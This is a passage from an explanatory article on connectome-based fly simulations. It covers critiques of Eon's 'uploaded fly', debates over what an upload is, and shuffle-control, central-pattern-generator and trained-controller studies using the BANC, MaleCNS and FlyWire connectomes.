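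The first reviewer agreed that Brunton's team was right to challenge Eon's claims and found the sphinx clever and vivid. But the reviewer pointed out that because Eon had disclosed so little, the team was trying to refute "an undefined target" and had to choose its own task, model and training method.

The reviewer's main complaint was that the team had not tested its explanation that the worm's connectome is only a source of varied activity. If so, other sources should work too. The reviewer suggested replacing the connectome with a random network, a shuffled copy of the connectome, or some other simple system that changes over time. Comparing how well the fly walks with each would show whether the worm's wiring contributes anything more. The version eLife published in August includes none of these tests.

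The second outcome isn't absurd, because worms move by bending their bodies in waves, and two of the reviewers pointed out that worms' nervous systems are good at producing rhythms. The decoder might have adapted a real rhythm circuit in the worm to six legs. The third reviewer suggested that this would resemble what the fly's own nerve cord does with a rhythm, and so might have some scientific meaning, but doubted that a worm's connectome would do as well at visual navigation, which needs more than a repeating cycle.

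The first reviewer also thought the warning should apply beyond Eon. Published virtual animals that learn by imitation, including flybody, can be misread in the same way, even though their developers have released the methods. The reviewer asked Brunton's team to discuss why modellers sometimes justify the training as a stand-in for the tuning that a nervous system undergoes as an animal develops.

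The third reviewer asked the hardest question, which was how Brunton and colleagues would have known whether their model was meaningful if they had used a fly's brain and connected the senses properly. They knew from the start that the sphinx, their actual model, was nonsense because they had given it a worm's brain. The sphinx still walks realistically, so realistic walking would not have shown that a model with a fly's brain was meaningful. They would have had to change the wiring and see whether the behaviour changed too, or compare the simulated neurons with recordings from real ones.

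### How closely the sphinx resembles Eon's fly

Eon and Brunton's team joined brain to body in different ways:

| | Digital sphinx | Eon's fly |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Worm, 302 neurons | Fly, about 140,000 neurons |
| Sensory input | Random mixtures of joint readings | Mostly neurons with a known role, at rates chosen by hand |
| Neurons read | The worm's motor neurons | Probably about ten cells with known effects in flies |
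| Route to the legs | Trained decoder sets 42 torques | Hand-set rules send commands to controllers |
| Behaviours | Walking | Walking, turning, grooming and feeding |
| Public code | The whole model | The brain model |

The most important difference is the decoder. A trained network with many adjustable values can learn to use almost any activity, including activity from the wrong animal. Eon says its team set the mappings by hand, which probably means choosing a few dozen numbers at most. Nobody could turn a worm's neural activity into realistic leg movements that way. If Eon's description is right, the warning about decoders doesn't apply to its interface. It would apply if Eon had trained a network to interpret the brain model's activity, and The Transmitter's report of reinforcement learning leaves that possible.

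Eon's fly may depend on its brain for walking even less than the sphinx does, though. In the model Brunton and colleagues describe, information about the legs passes through the worm's neurons before reaching the decoder, so silencing those neurons would probably ruin the walk. NeuroMechFly's walking controller, by contrast, needs only a constant forward command.

The sphinx shows that realistic walking is poor evidence for a brain model. But it has nothing comparable to Eon's switches between walking, grooming and feeding, the part of the demonstration that depends most on the fly's wiring. Brunton's team did not test whether a wrong brain could also switch behaviours at the right moments.

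### What people mean by "upload"

Part of the argument is about what "upload" means. Zeleznikow-Johnston's essay argues that a model or simulation captures some features of an animal, whereas an upload is supposed to be that animal, running on different hardware. An uploaded photo is the photo, and nobody would call a rough sketch of it a partial upload. By this standard, an uploaded fly should do everything the original could do, including respond to new situations as the original would have.

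Whole-brain emulation is the main proposal for achieving this. The essay explains it by comparing a weather forecast with an emulator for an old games console. A forecast relies on approximations and fails if run too far ahead. The emulator reproduces the logic of the console's hardware, so its makers can expect it to run games they never tested. Nobody yet knows how much of a brain's biology an emulation has to reproduce before its makers can have the same confidence in it.

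The scientists and philosophers who spoke to The Verge objected to Eon's claim for different reasons:

- Alexander Bates said the claim of a real uploaded animal was not credible, and that Eon should compare the fly's behaviour with real data using clearly defined measures. He also observed that "the fly does not fly".
- Shahab Bakhtiari, who leads a neuroscience and AI laboratory at the University of Montreal, called it an open question whether an uploaded animal is possible at all. He wanted a technical report with enough detail for others to reproduce the work.
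- Aran Nayebi, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, said Eon was "not even close" to capturing the full brain, because its model lacks transmitters and the strengths of connections.
- Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, would drop the phrase "uploaded animal" altogether, since an emulated brain leaves the rest of the animal behind.
- Tom McClelland, a philosopher at Cambridge, allowed that Eon might at best have uploaded some of the fly's mind, and so some of the fly.

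Nayebi's point is slightly too strong, because the brain model does include estimates of both, though not measurements.

Kenneth Hayworth, a connectomics researcher and president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, was the harshest critic. He supports the goal of uploading and wants scientists to preserve brains for it. But in a statement on X, he called the video misleading and accused Eon of trying to raise money by claiming a victory that belongs to future researchers. He would accept that a similar video showed an upload if all the simulated neurons behaved as they do in a real fly doing the same thing. Researchers would first have to measure the electrical and molecular properties of each type of neuron and synapse, which he expects to take years and possibly decades.

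Andregg stood by his claim after The Verge put the criticism to him. He conceded that the fly is not a perfect replica and said Eon had never called it one. He doesn't regard uploading as "a binary concept" and spoke of "different levels" of upload. He considers Eon's fly a minimum viable product, the term start-ups use for the simplest version of a product worth releasing.

Song likewise calls the fly a partial upload. She compares the simulated brain to a person controlling a video game character. The brain model indicates roughly which way to go, and other software moves the body. The comparison is fair, and in making it she concedes most of what the critics say about the legs.

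The essay objects that the idea of partial uploads is too broad. If a model with some real wiring and some correct behaviour counts, then the 2024 brain model was a partial upload before it had a body, and so are the visual model and almost any simulation that uses anatomical data. Andregg could answer that levels of uploading are useful if someone defines them, much as engineers grade other technologies by how far they have progressed. But Eon has not said what the levels are or which one its fly has reached, so no one can tell from the term "partial upload" what the fly can do.

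Shiu conceded to The Transmitter that the result is not "a full blown copy of a fly". He prefers to call it an "embodied model" or a "digital twin". The first name is better, because a digital twin is normally a model of one particular object, such as a jet engine, that engineers update with measurements from it. Eon's fly has no single original because its parts come from several flies, and The Verge's reporter asked which of them Eon was supposed to have uploaded.

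### Can an upload be imperfect?

Readers of a forum copy of *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argued over how exact an upload would have to be. One reader thought Eon had made a sensible trade-off. This reader argued that artificial neural networks keep working when engineers delete connections, round off the weights or add noise, and that real brains should tolerate rough copying at least as well because they evolved to run on noisy parts. On this view, researchers should connect imperfect pieces first and learn from what fails.

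Another reader replied that rounding errors are mostly independent, while the errors in a brain model may not be. If a neuron sums 100 equal inputs and each is wrong by about 30% at random, the errors mostly cancel and the total is wrong by about 3%. If all 100 are wrong by 30% in the same direction, the total is also wrong by 30%. The reader gave the example of LSD. A tiny dose changes how an entire human brain works because the drug alters many synapses in the same way.

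Fly models contain both random and systematic errors. Individual mistakes in tracing neurons are probably close to random, at least within one region, but giving a whole transmitter the wrong sign is a systematic error. Shiu and his colleagues could tell that making glutamate excitatory was a mistake because they already knew how real flies respond to bitter food. The same kind of error could go unnoticed in situations where nobody has recorded what flies do.

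The first reader accepted the risk but thought a few well-chosen tests could expose most large errors of this kind, since a drug like LSD also changes small groups of neurons in a dish. How many tests are needed is an empirical question that Eon's video doesn't help answer, because the body's controllers would hide many of the errors.

### Tests for an emulation

Carboncopies Foundation argues that an emulation should be judged by whether its internal activity matches the real brain's, including when the animal is doing nothing in particular. Finishing a task, such as getting through a maze, is enough for an AI program to succeed, however it does so, but not for an emulation. The foundation suggests checking whether a simulated fly has a working internal compass, whether its responses depend on its state as a real fly's do, and whether it retains the memories of the individual fly that researchers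 scanned.

Neuroscientists know what activity to look for in the compass. Zeleznikow-Johnston asks in an essay whether Eon found it, but Eon hasn't reported whether it did. The brain model has no hunger or other internal states, so it would fail the second test.

A test of memory would be the most convincing. Researchers could train a fly to avoid an odour, map its brain and see whether the simulation avoided the odour too. Eon's brain model might fail this test even with a perfect map, because it gives every synapse the same strength. A memory that the fly had stored by weakening synapses, without losing any, would be missing from the simulation.

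The foundation also suggests looking for the rhythms of central pattern generators among the simulated neurons, but this doesn't suit the model because the generators for walking lie outside the FlyWire map.

### What Eon has published since

In its March post, Eon said it was drafting a framework for specifying the fidelity of brain emulations and uploads. It expected to share the framework in the "medium-term future" and invite comments. The framework could define Andregg's levels, but Eon does not appear to have released it as of early December 2026.

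Eon does not appear to have published control experiments or a paper on the fly. The Carboncopies Foundation invited Eon to take part in the Brain Emulation Challenge, the foundation's project on testing emulations.

As a control that requires no new biology, Eon could shuffle the FlyWire weights, keep every other setting from the video, and count how often the fly still grooms when dusty and eats when it reaches food.

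## Replacing the built-in walking controller with the fly's own nerve cord

Other groups have already run this kind of control on simulated flies, using BANC and MaleCNS, the two connectomes that include the nerve cord. A simulation built on either one can follow a signal from a sensory neuron through the brain and cord to each leg's motor neurons, using the wiring of a single animal. In principle, that wiring could replace both Eon's hand-set readout and the software that moves the legs.

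### Two maps that continue past the neck

To make BANC, Bates and colleagues cut a fly's brain and nerve cord into 7,010 slices, and 155 people spent 38.6 person-years correcting the software's tracing of the neurons. *Nature* published the map on 8 June 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented MaleCNS for Google on 3 September in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is*. *Cell* published the MaleCNS paper that month, according to 许 (2026) in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, an article for a Chinese science newspaper.

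Mauricio Muñoz Arias, an engineer at the University of Groningen, used both maps in *The cyborg fly* and gives these sizes:

| | BANC | MaleCNS |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | One female | One male |
| Neurons | 155,858 | 166,700 |
| Sensory neurons | 16,151 | 17,937 |
| Motor neurons | 805 | 815 |
| Synapses | 41.8 million | 124 million |

The synapse-detection software and unfinished tracing probably explain much of why the male's synapse count is three times the female's. In BANC, only 18% of the detected synapses have an identified cell on both sides. Muñoz Arias had to make the synapses weaker for MaleCNS, 0.18 mV compared with 0.275 mV, because stronger ones made the response to sugar spread too widely.

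Rachel Wilson, one of the researchers behind BANC, told The Transmitter that a connectome without the body's connections was "kind of a brain in a vat". Her team used the synapses along the paths between neurons to estimate how strongly each neuron could influence every other. For most motor neurons, the strongest influence came from sensory neurons in the same part of the body. Weaker long-range connections, many through the neck, link these local loops. The estimate does not account for whether a connection excites or inhibits, so it measures closeness in the network rather than function. But if it is roughly right, Eon's fly lacks the connections that act most directly on the legs.

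Even with the nerve cord added, someone still has to set by hand the numbers that determine how a motor neuron's spike affects a joint. In one of the actuators in *The cyborg fly*, each spike raises a muscle's activation *a* by 0.4 × (1 − *a*), and the activation then decays with a time constant of 12 ms. A motor neuron firing steadily at 50 Hz would keep its muscle at about 22% of full activation on average. Changing the decay time would change the force that the same spikes produce.

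### A walking rhythm from three neurons

A nerve cord that replaced the oscillators would have to produce its own stepping rhythm. Biologists have long known that many animals can walk without input from the brain, but not which neurons make the rhythm. John Tuthill told The Transmitter that in textbooks, "people just draw a circle and write CPG in it", where CPG stands for central pattern generator.

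Tuthill's group looked for the circuit in simulation. Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, started from an earlier map of a male's nerve cord and simulated the 4,604 neurons most relevant to the front legs. Frontier's *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking* (2026) dates the *Nature* version of the study to 28 October 2026. The team used a rate model, which gives each neuron a smoothly varying firing rate *r* instead of individual spikes:

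*τ*<sub>i</sub> d*r*<sub>i</sub>/d*t* = −*r*<sub>i</sub> + *F*<sub>i</sub>(*I*<sub>i</sub> + *b* Σ<sub>j</sub> *w*<sub>ij</sub> *r*<sub>j</sub> − *θ*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *w* is the signed synapse count, *b* scales all the synapses, *I* is outside input and *θ* is a threshold. The function *F* is zero below the threshold and levels off at a maximum rate. Nobody has measured these properties for most fly neurons, so the team drew them at random from plausible ranges and repeated each simulation many times. No neuron in the model could produce a rhythm on its own.

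The team then gave steady input to each of the 933 excitatory descending neurons, one at a time. Only 37 produced a strong rhythm in the leg motor neurons. DNg100, also called BDN2, was among the best. Sapkal and colleagues slowed walking flies by silencing this neuron, but Eon reads oDN1 instead.

To find the source of the rhythm, Pugliese and colleagues stimulated DNg100 and deleted interneurons one at a time, restoring any whose loss stopped the oscillation. In 636 of 1,024 attempts, the same three neurons remained. DNg100 excites the first, E1, which excites the second, E2. E2 excites the third, an inhibitory neuron called I1, which silences E1 and E2 after a delay. I1 then loses its input and falls quiet, so the cycle can start again. In a female's nerve cord, the most common result was a four-neuron circuit that included E1 and E2 but had a different inhibitory neuron.

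A rough calculation gives the frequency of the main loop, in which E1 excites E2, E2 excites I1 and I1 inhibits E1. Inhibition supplies half a cycle of delay, so the three neurons must supply the other half, or 60 degrees each. A neuron with a time constant of 20 ms lags by 60 degrees at tan 60° / (2π × 0.020 s), which is about 14 Hz. Each leg of a walking fly takes roughly 7 to 15 steps a second. The calculation leaves out the circuit's other connections, but it explains how neurons with ordinary time constants can produce a realistic stepping rate.

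The model also predicted that stronger input to DNg100 would speed up the rhythm. In seven headless flies, brighter light on the DNg100 neurons made the legs step faster, although the difference between the two brightest settings was not statistically significant. Tests in real flies also confirmed the model's prediction that another type of descending neuron, DNb08, would produce rhythmic leg movements.

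To walk, a fly must also coordinate the rhythms of its different legs. When the team activated DNg100 on both sides, muscles within a leg kept a consistent order, but the left and right legs had no fixed timing relative to each other. Something else has to coordinate the legs, perhaps feedback from the legs themselves, which this simulation left out.

### How much of the walking BANC controlled

In October 2026, Minnick and colleagues connected a simulated whole nervous system, the untrained BANC network, to the same body model Eon had used. The simulated fly reached 30.25 of 32 odour sources, compared with 5.80 when the network's wiring was shuffled.

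Their network contains motor neurons for all six legs, but those neurons did not move the joints. NeuroMechFly's oscillators did. Every 50 ms, the software counted the spikes in each leg's pool of 63 to 70 motor neurons and used the count to set the size of that leg's steps:

step size = 1 + 0.8 × (*c* − *b*) / *s*

Here *c* is the leg's smoothed spike count, *b* is its usual count and *s* is the average usual count over the six legs. The smoothing takes about 300 ms to register most of a change, while a step lasts 83 ms, so the readout would have averaged away any stepping rhythm in the motor neurons. BANC's nerve cord adjusted the built-in controller through six numbers instead of the normal two, but didn't replace it.

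The team also tested whether the wiring could steer the body without a programmed turning rule. With no other activity in the network, each DNa02 cell turned the body away from its own side, the opposite of what happens in real flies. The cell excited the leg motor neurons on its own side, and the software converted the extra spikes into longer strides on that side.

Any inhibition from DNa02 had no effect because the leg motor neurons were otherwise silent. When Minnick and colleagues added steady input to the smell receptors, enough activity spread through the network for DNa01 to turn the fly correctly from either side, though DNa02 did so only from the right. Eon avoids this problem by setting the turn direction in the readout, based on experiments. Replacing that hand-set rule with real wiring can therefore make steering worse unless the simulation also has realistic background activity.

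The smell experiment compared the fly with a random walk at the same speed, which reached 2.20 sources, and with a program that knew every source's position, which reached 29.00 if walls stopped it. The team also saved the leg commands from each run and replayed them without the network, from a starting position rotated by 30 degrees. The flies then reached 0.07 sources per run, compared with 3.29 when their senses were working. The flies needed feedback from their senses, but this test can't show whether the connectome or the written odour rule used it.

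### Five ways to shuffle a connectome

A single kind of shuffle doesn't show which feature of the wiring matters. If a program reassigns every connection at random, it destroys the exact partners of each neuron, but also the separation between left and right and between the eyes and the legs. *The cyborg fly* therefore used five:

| Shuffle | What the program rearranges | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
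| Whole system | Targets anywhere in the nervous system | Each neuron's sign and total output |
| Class | Targets within a broad class, such as interneurons on the left of the cord | Which classes connect |
| Type | Targets within a cell type | Which cell types connect |
| Type and leg | Targets within a type and a leg's segment of the cord | Which types connect, and in which leg |
| Counts | Synapse counts among each neuron's outputs | Who connects to whom |

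A result counts as dependent on the wiring if the real network falls outside the range of all the shuffled ones. This is a weak test with five shuffled networks, because if the wiring made no difference, the real network would be equally likely to take any of the six places in the ranking and would come first or last one time in three. Muñoz Arias treats such results as hints unless other shuffles, measurements or connectomes agree. BANC lacks cell types for a quarter of its neurons, so the program shuffled those within classes instead.

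Feeding passed several of these tests, as described earlier. For the legs, the clearest result was a reflex. When something pushed the joint between the femur and the tibia, sensors in the leg activated motor neurons that resisted the push. Late in the push, the joint moved 27% less with MaleCNS than it did with its motors off, and 12% less with BANC. The reflex persisted in 39 of 40 tests with different actuators (simulated muscles and motors). For most actuators, every type-shuffled and count-shuffled network resisted the push less well than the original, so the reflex depends on wiring more specific than cell type. But with the simplest actuator, BANC did no better than its shuffled copies.

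The leg rhythm was harder to reproduce. In the usual spiking model, at most 5% of 4,320 runs produced a rhythm. After switching to the rate model of Pugliese and colleagues, Muñoz Arias found a rhythm of 11 to 14 Hz in an average of 5.25 of the six legs with MaleCNS and three with BANC. For the shuffling tests, he set the input so that each connectome produced a rhythm in 4.75 legs. Count shuffling almost eliminated the rhythm. Type shuffling reduced it to between 0 and 2.75 legs, partly because it moved inputs from one leg to another. When type shuffling also kept each neuron in its own leg segment, some networks recovered the rhythm, and the range was 1.25 to 5.25 legs.

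The two studies' findings are more consistent than they seem. Pugliese and colleagues found that the rhythm tolerated random errors of up to 10% in the synapse counts. Shuffling the counts is a much larger change, since it can swap a connection of three synapses with one of a hundred. The rhythm can persist despite small errors in the map, which is encouraging for anyone using an imperfect connectome. But it stops when the difference between strong and weak connections is lost.

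### No standing and no six-legged gait

The simulated fly could not stand with either connectome. Its height was 0.75 to 0.86 mm, the same as when it was limp, compared with 1.1 to 1.5 mm when the software replayed a real standing posture. With all six feet on the ground, it moved an average of 1.5 legs at a time and tipped over. The six legs never coordinated, but with sensory feedback the front legs alternated in 88 to 100% of runs, which suggests that feedback supplies some of the left-right timing that Pugliese's model lacked.

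Muñoz Arias suggests three possible causes. Synapse counts may be poor estimates of connection strength. The simulation leaves out neuromodulators and most gap junctions. The virtual body may also differ from a real one in its passive springiness and damping, which help determine what the nervous system has to do. The results can't distinguish between these explanations. They show only that the wiring fails to make the fly stand with these neuron models and this body, so real nerve-cord wiring may still be sufficient for standing.

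Because neither connectome could make the simulated fly walk, Muñoz Arias used NeuroMechFly's hybrid controller for the walking tests, in which the leg motor neurons had no effect on the legs. Even with a complete nerve cord, the simulated fly walked much as Eon's probably does, through a few descending neurons and an engineered controller.

Two other preprints from 2026 study similar questions, according to *The cyborg fly*. Amandeep ran both connectomes in a walking body, along with a graded set of shuffled networks, and Aldunate Rodríguez listed behaviours that do and do not emerge from MaleCNS.

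### How one number produced the navigation

Minnick's odour results looked much better, but Muñoz Arias rebuilt the system and traced the navigation to the written odour rule. Shuffling had mattered only because it changed the valence *v*, the one number the network supplies to that rule.

The rebuilt fly missed the original's score by more than the 15 percentage points he had allowed in advance, so it wasn't an exact copy, but shuffling hurt it in the same way. The table sets the valence in each network beside the results:

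| Network | Valence supplied by the network | Sources reached with that valence | Sources reached with *v* fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real BANC wiring | 1.50 | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Whole-system shuffle | 0.15 | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| Mushroom body removed | 0 | 2.7 | 24.8 |

The result follows from the rule's arithmetic. The rule shortens the steps on the stronger side by a factor of 1 − 0.8 × |*e*| × *v*, where *v* is the network's valence, and Minnick and colleagues did not let this factor fall below 0.3. The difference term *e* is close to its maximum size of 1 even when the concentrations differ by only 1%. With the real network's valence of 1.41 in the original study, the factor is held at 0.3, and the fly turns as sharply as the rule allows. With the shuffled network's 0.11, the factor is 0.91, and the fly barely turns. Any valence above 0.875 produces the same sharpest turn, so the network's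 output only had to be positive and large enough.

The neurons behind *v* produced nearly the same total output in every run with the real wiring, averaging between 153.7 and 154.9 spikes per step. The network's Kenyon cells fired whether or not there was an odour, so its output gave the fly no information about where the food was.

Minnick and colleagues had found much of this themselves. When they fixed *v* at 1.44 in a separate arena with three sources, flies with shuffled wiring reached an average of 2.55 sources, and flies without a mushroom body reached all three. They concluded that the damage lay at the mushroom body's output. Their discussion is more careful than their abstract, where they write that navigation needs the measured wiring. That is true only of this particular interface, because the shuffled network happens to produce a small *v*.

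Their learning experiment has the same structure. Weakening certain synapses in the mushroom body during training lowered *v* from 1.41 to −0.33. This reversed the effect of the odour rule, and none of the 20 trained flies reached the source. Training without the odour had almost the same effect, because the Kenyon cells fired even without it. After the team weakened the synapses responsible for that constant activity, only flies trained with the odour learned to avoid it. The connectome then made the change in *v* depend on what the fly had smelled, but the written rule still converted that change into a turn.

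### Better controls for Eon's fly

Muñoz Arias concludes that a shuffled-network test is "only as specific as the interface it runs through". Eon's interface carries very little information from the brain to the body, so a simple shuffle of FlyWire could be misleading.

If Eon shuffled the whole network and kept its settings, the descending neuron aDN1 would probably stop firing and the fly would stop grooming. This would be weak evidence that the real wiring directs signals to the right outputs, because Eon chose the grooming threshold for the real network, and a weaker signal might still carry the same information. A fairer test would adjust the threshold and input strengths separately for each shuffled network, then count how often dust makes the fly groom, how often sugar makes it feed, and how often it mixes up the two responses. Mix-ups would be evidence that the real wiring does direct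 signals to the right outputs. If the shuffled flies still matched each response to the right stimulus, the real wiring would have contributed only the strength of the signal.

The settings matter a lot, as a result from MaleCNS shows. Muñoz Arias scaled the valence separately for each network, so shuffling the wiring did not automatically make it small. With this scaling, the shuffled fly kept a valence of 1.27 and reached 23.6 odour sources, while the fly with real wiring reached 19.7.

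Eon could also borrow the replay test. It could record the speed and turn commands from a successful walk to the banana, rotate the fly's starting position and play the same commands back. If the fly still reached the food, its senses weren't guiding it. If it missed but a fly with working senses reached the food, sensory feedback would matter, and swapping the taste inputs could then show what used that feedback.

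Type shuffling would be the most demanding test of the map. Feeding survived it in the BANC and MaleCNS connectomes, so Eon's fly would probably still eat afterwards. If it did, the behaviour in the video wouldn't depend on a copy of one particular fly's brain. The connectome would still be useful, since someone had to discover which cell types connect and how strongly.

### Training a connectome to walk

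Other researchers accept that an untrained connectome won't produce coordinated walking, so they train the missing parts. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, February 2026) describes a controller built from the FlyWire connectome for flybody, Janelia's virtual fly. With this controller, flybody walks, turns and flies.

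For walking, a trained input network compresses 1,253 measurements into 32 numbers and passes them to the sensory neurons. Each neuron's state is 32 numbers rather than a voltage. The program repeatedly adds up the signals each neuron receives through the connectome and updates its state with a trained rule. A trained output network then turns the state of the outgoing neurons into 59 commands for the body. Training also adjusts a set of numbers for each neuron, while the connections stay fixed. The controller first learned to copy flybody's existing walking network, then improved through reinforcement learning.

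Jin and colleagues trained other networks in the same way and compared how far the body's orientation strayed from its target, in degrees:

| Controller | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Moderate turn | Sharp turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyWire connectome | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Shuffled, same number of connections per neuron | 7.8 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 13.6 |
| Random graph | 12.1 | 11.3 | 17.5 | 125.4 |
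| Ordinary neural network | 6.8 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 |

The connectome gave the lowest error in every case and learned fastest. But the shuffled network's error was only about three degrees higher on a straight walk, so with this much training, the ability to walk is on its own poor evidence that the wiring matters. Brunton and colleagues made the same point with a worm's connectome.

The advantage remained when Jin and colleagues removed the synapse counts and the distinction between excitatory and inhibitory cells, so it must come from the pattern of connections. Its biological significance is less clear, because a shuffle that preserves only the number of connections also breaks up cell types and mixes the left and right sides of the brain. Any network with a similar overall organisation might learn just as well. Shuffling within cell types would help to settle this, but they did not try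 it. They also treated glutamate as excitatory, the choice that stopped bitter taste from suppressing feeding in the 2024 brain model, though training apparently compensated for it.

This controller also has to be given a route, since 455 of its 1,253 inputs describe the path and orientation that the body should follow. The trained output network also has to substitute for the missing nerve cord.

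The release of MaleCNS prompted many hobby projects in September 2026 that connected simulated fly brains to Doom, Minecraft, a robot and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault looked at those whose code he could find and concluded that most lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had learned a single song and made little use of what it saw, while other projects trained such flexible software on top of the connectome that the wiring hardly mattered. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes an exception, in which a webcam and a small walking machine are connected to MaleCNS and the machine's motion sensors feed back into the simulated senses of balance and leg position. Its builder found that images sent to the photoreceptors got no further than the early visual system, because many cells there don't spike in a real fly and so are silent in a spiking model. The software therefore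 bypasses them and stimulates the motion detectors directly.

Researchers at Janelia are now combining training with a map of the nerve cord. According to a news report by 许, they presented a model at the Society for Neuroscience meeting in November 2026 that connects motor neurons to 96 leg muscles, and sensory neurons to thousands of bristles and other receptors. When the team prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, activity in a group of its descending neurons was similar to recordings from real flies making the same movements. Activating those simulated neurons during forward walking also turned the fly. Agreement with recordings is better evidence than a realistic walk, especially if the team did not use those recordings in training. The researchers had not yet released the model, and 许 does not mention a comparison with shuffled wiring.
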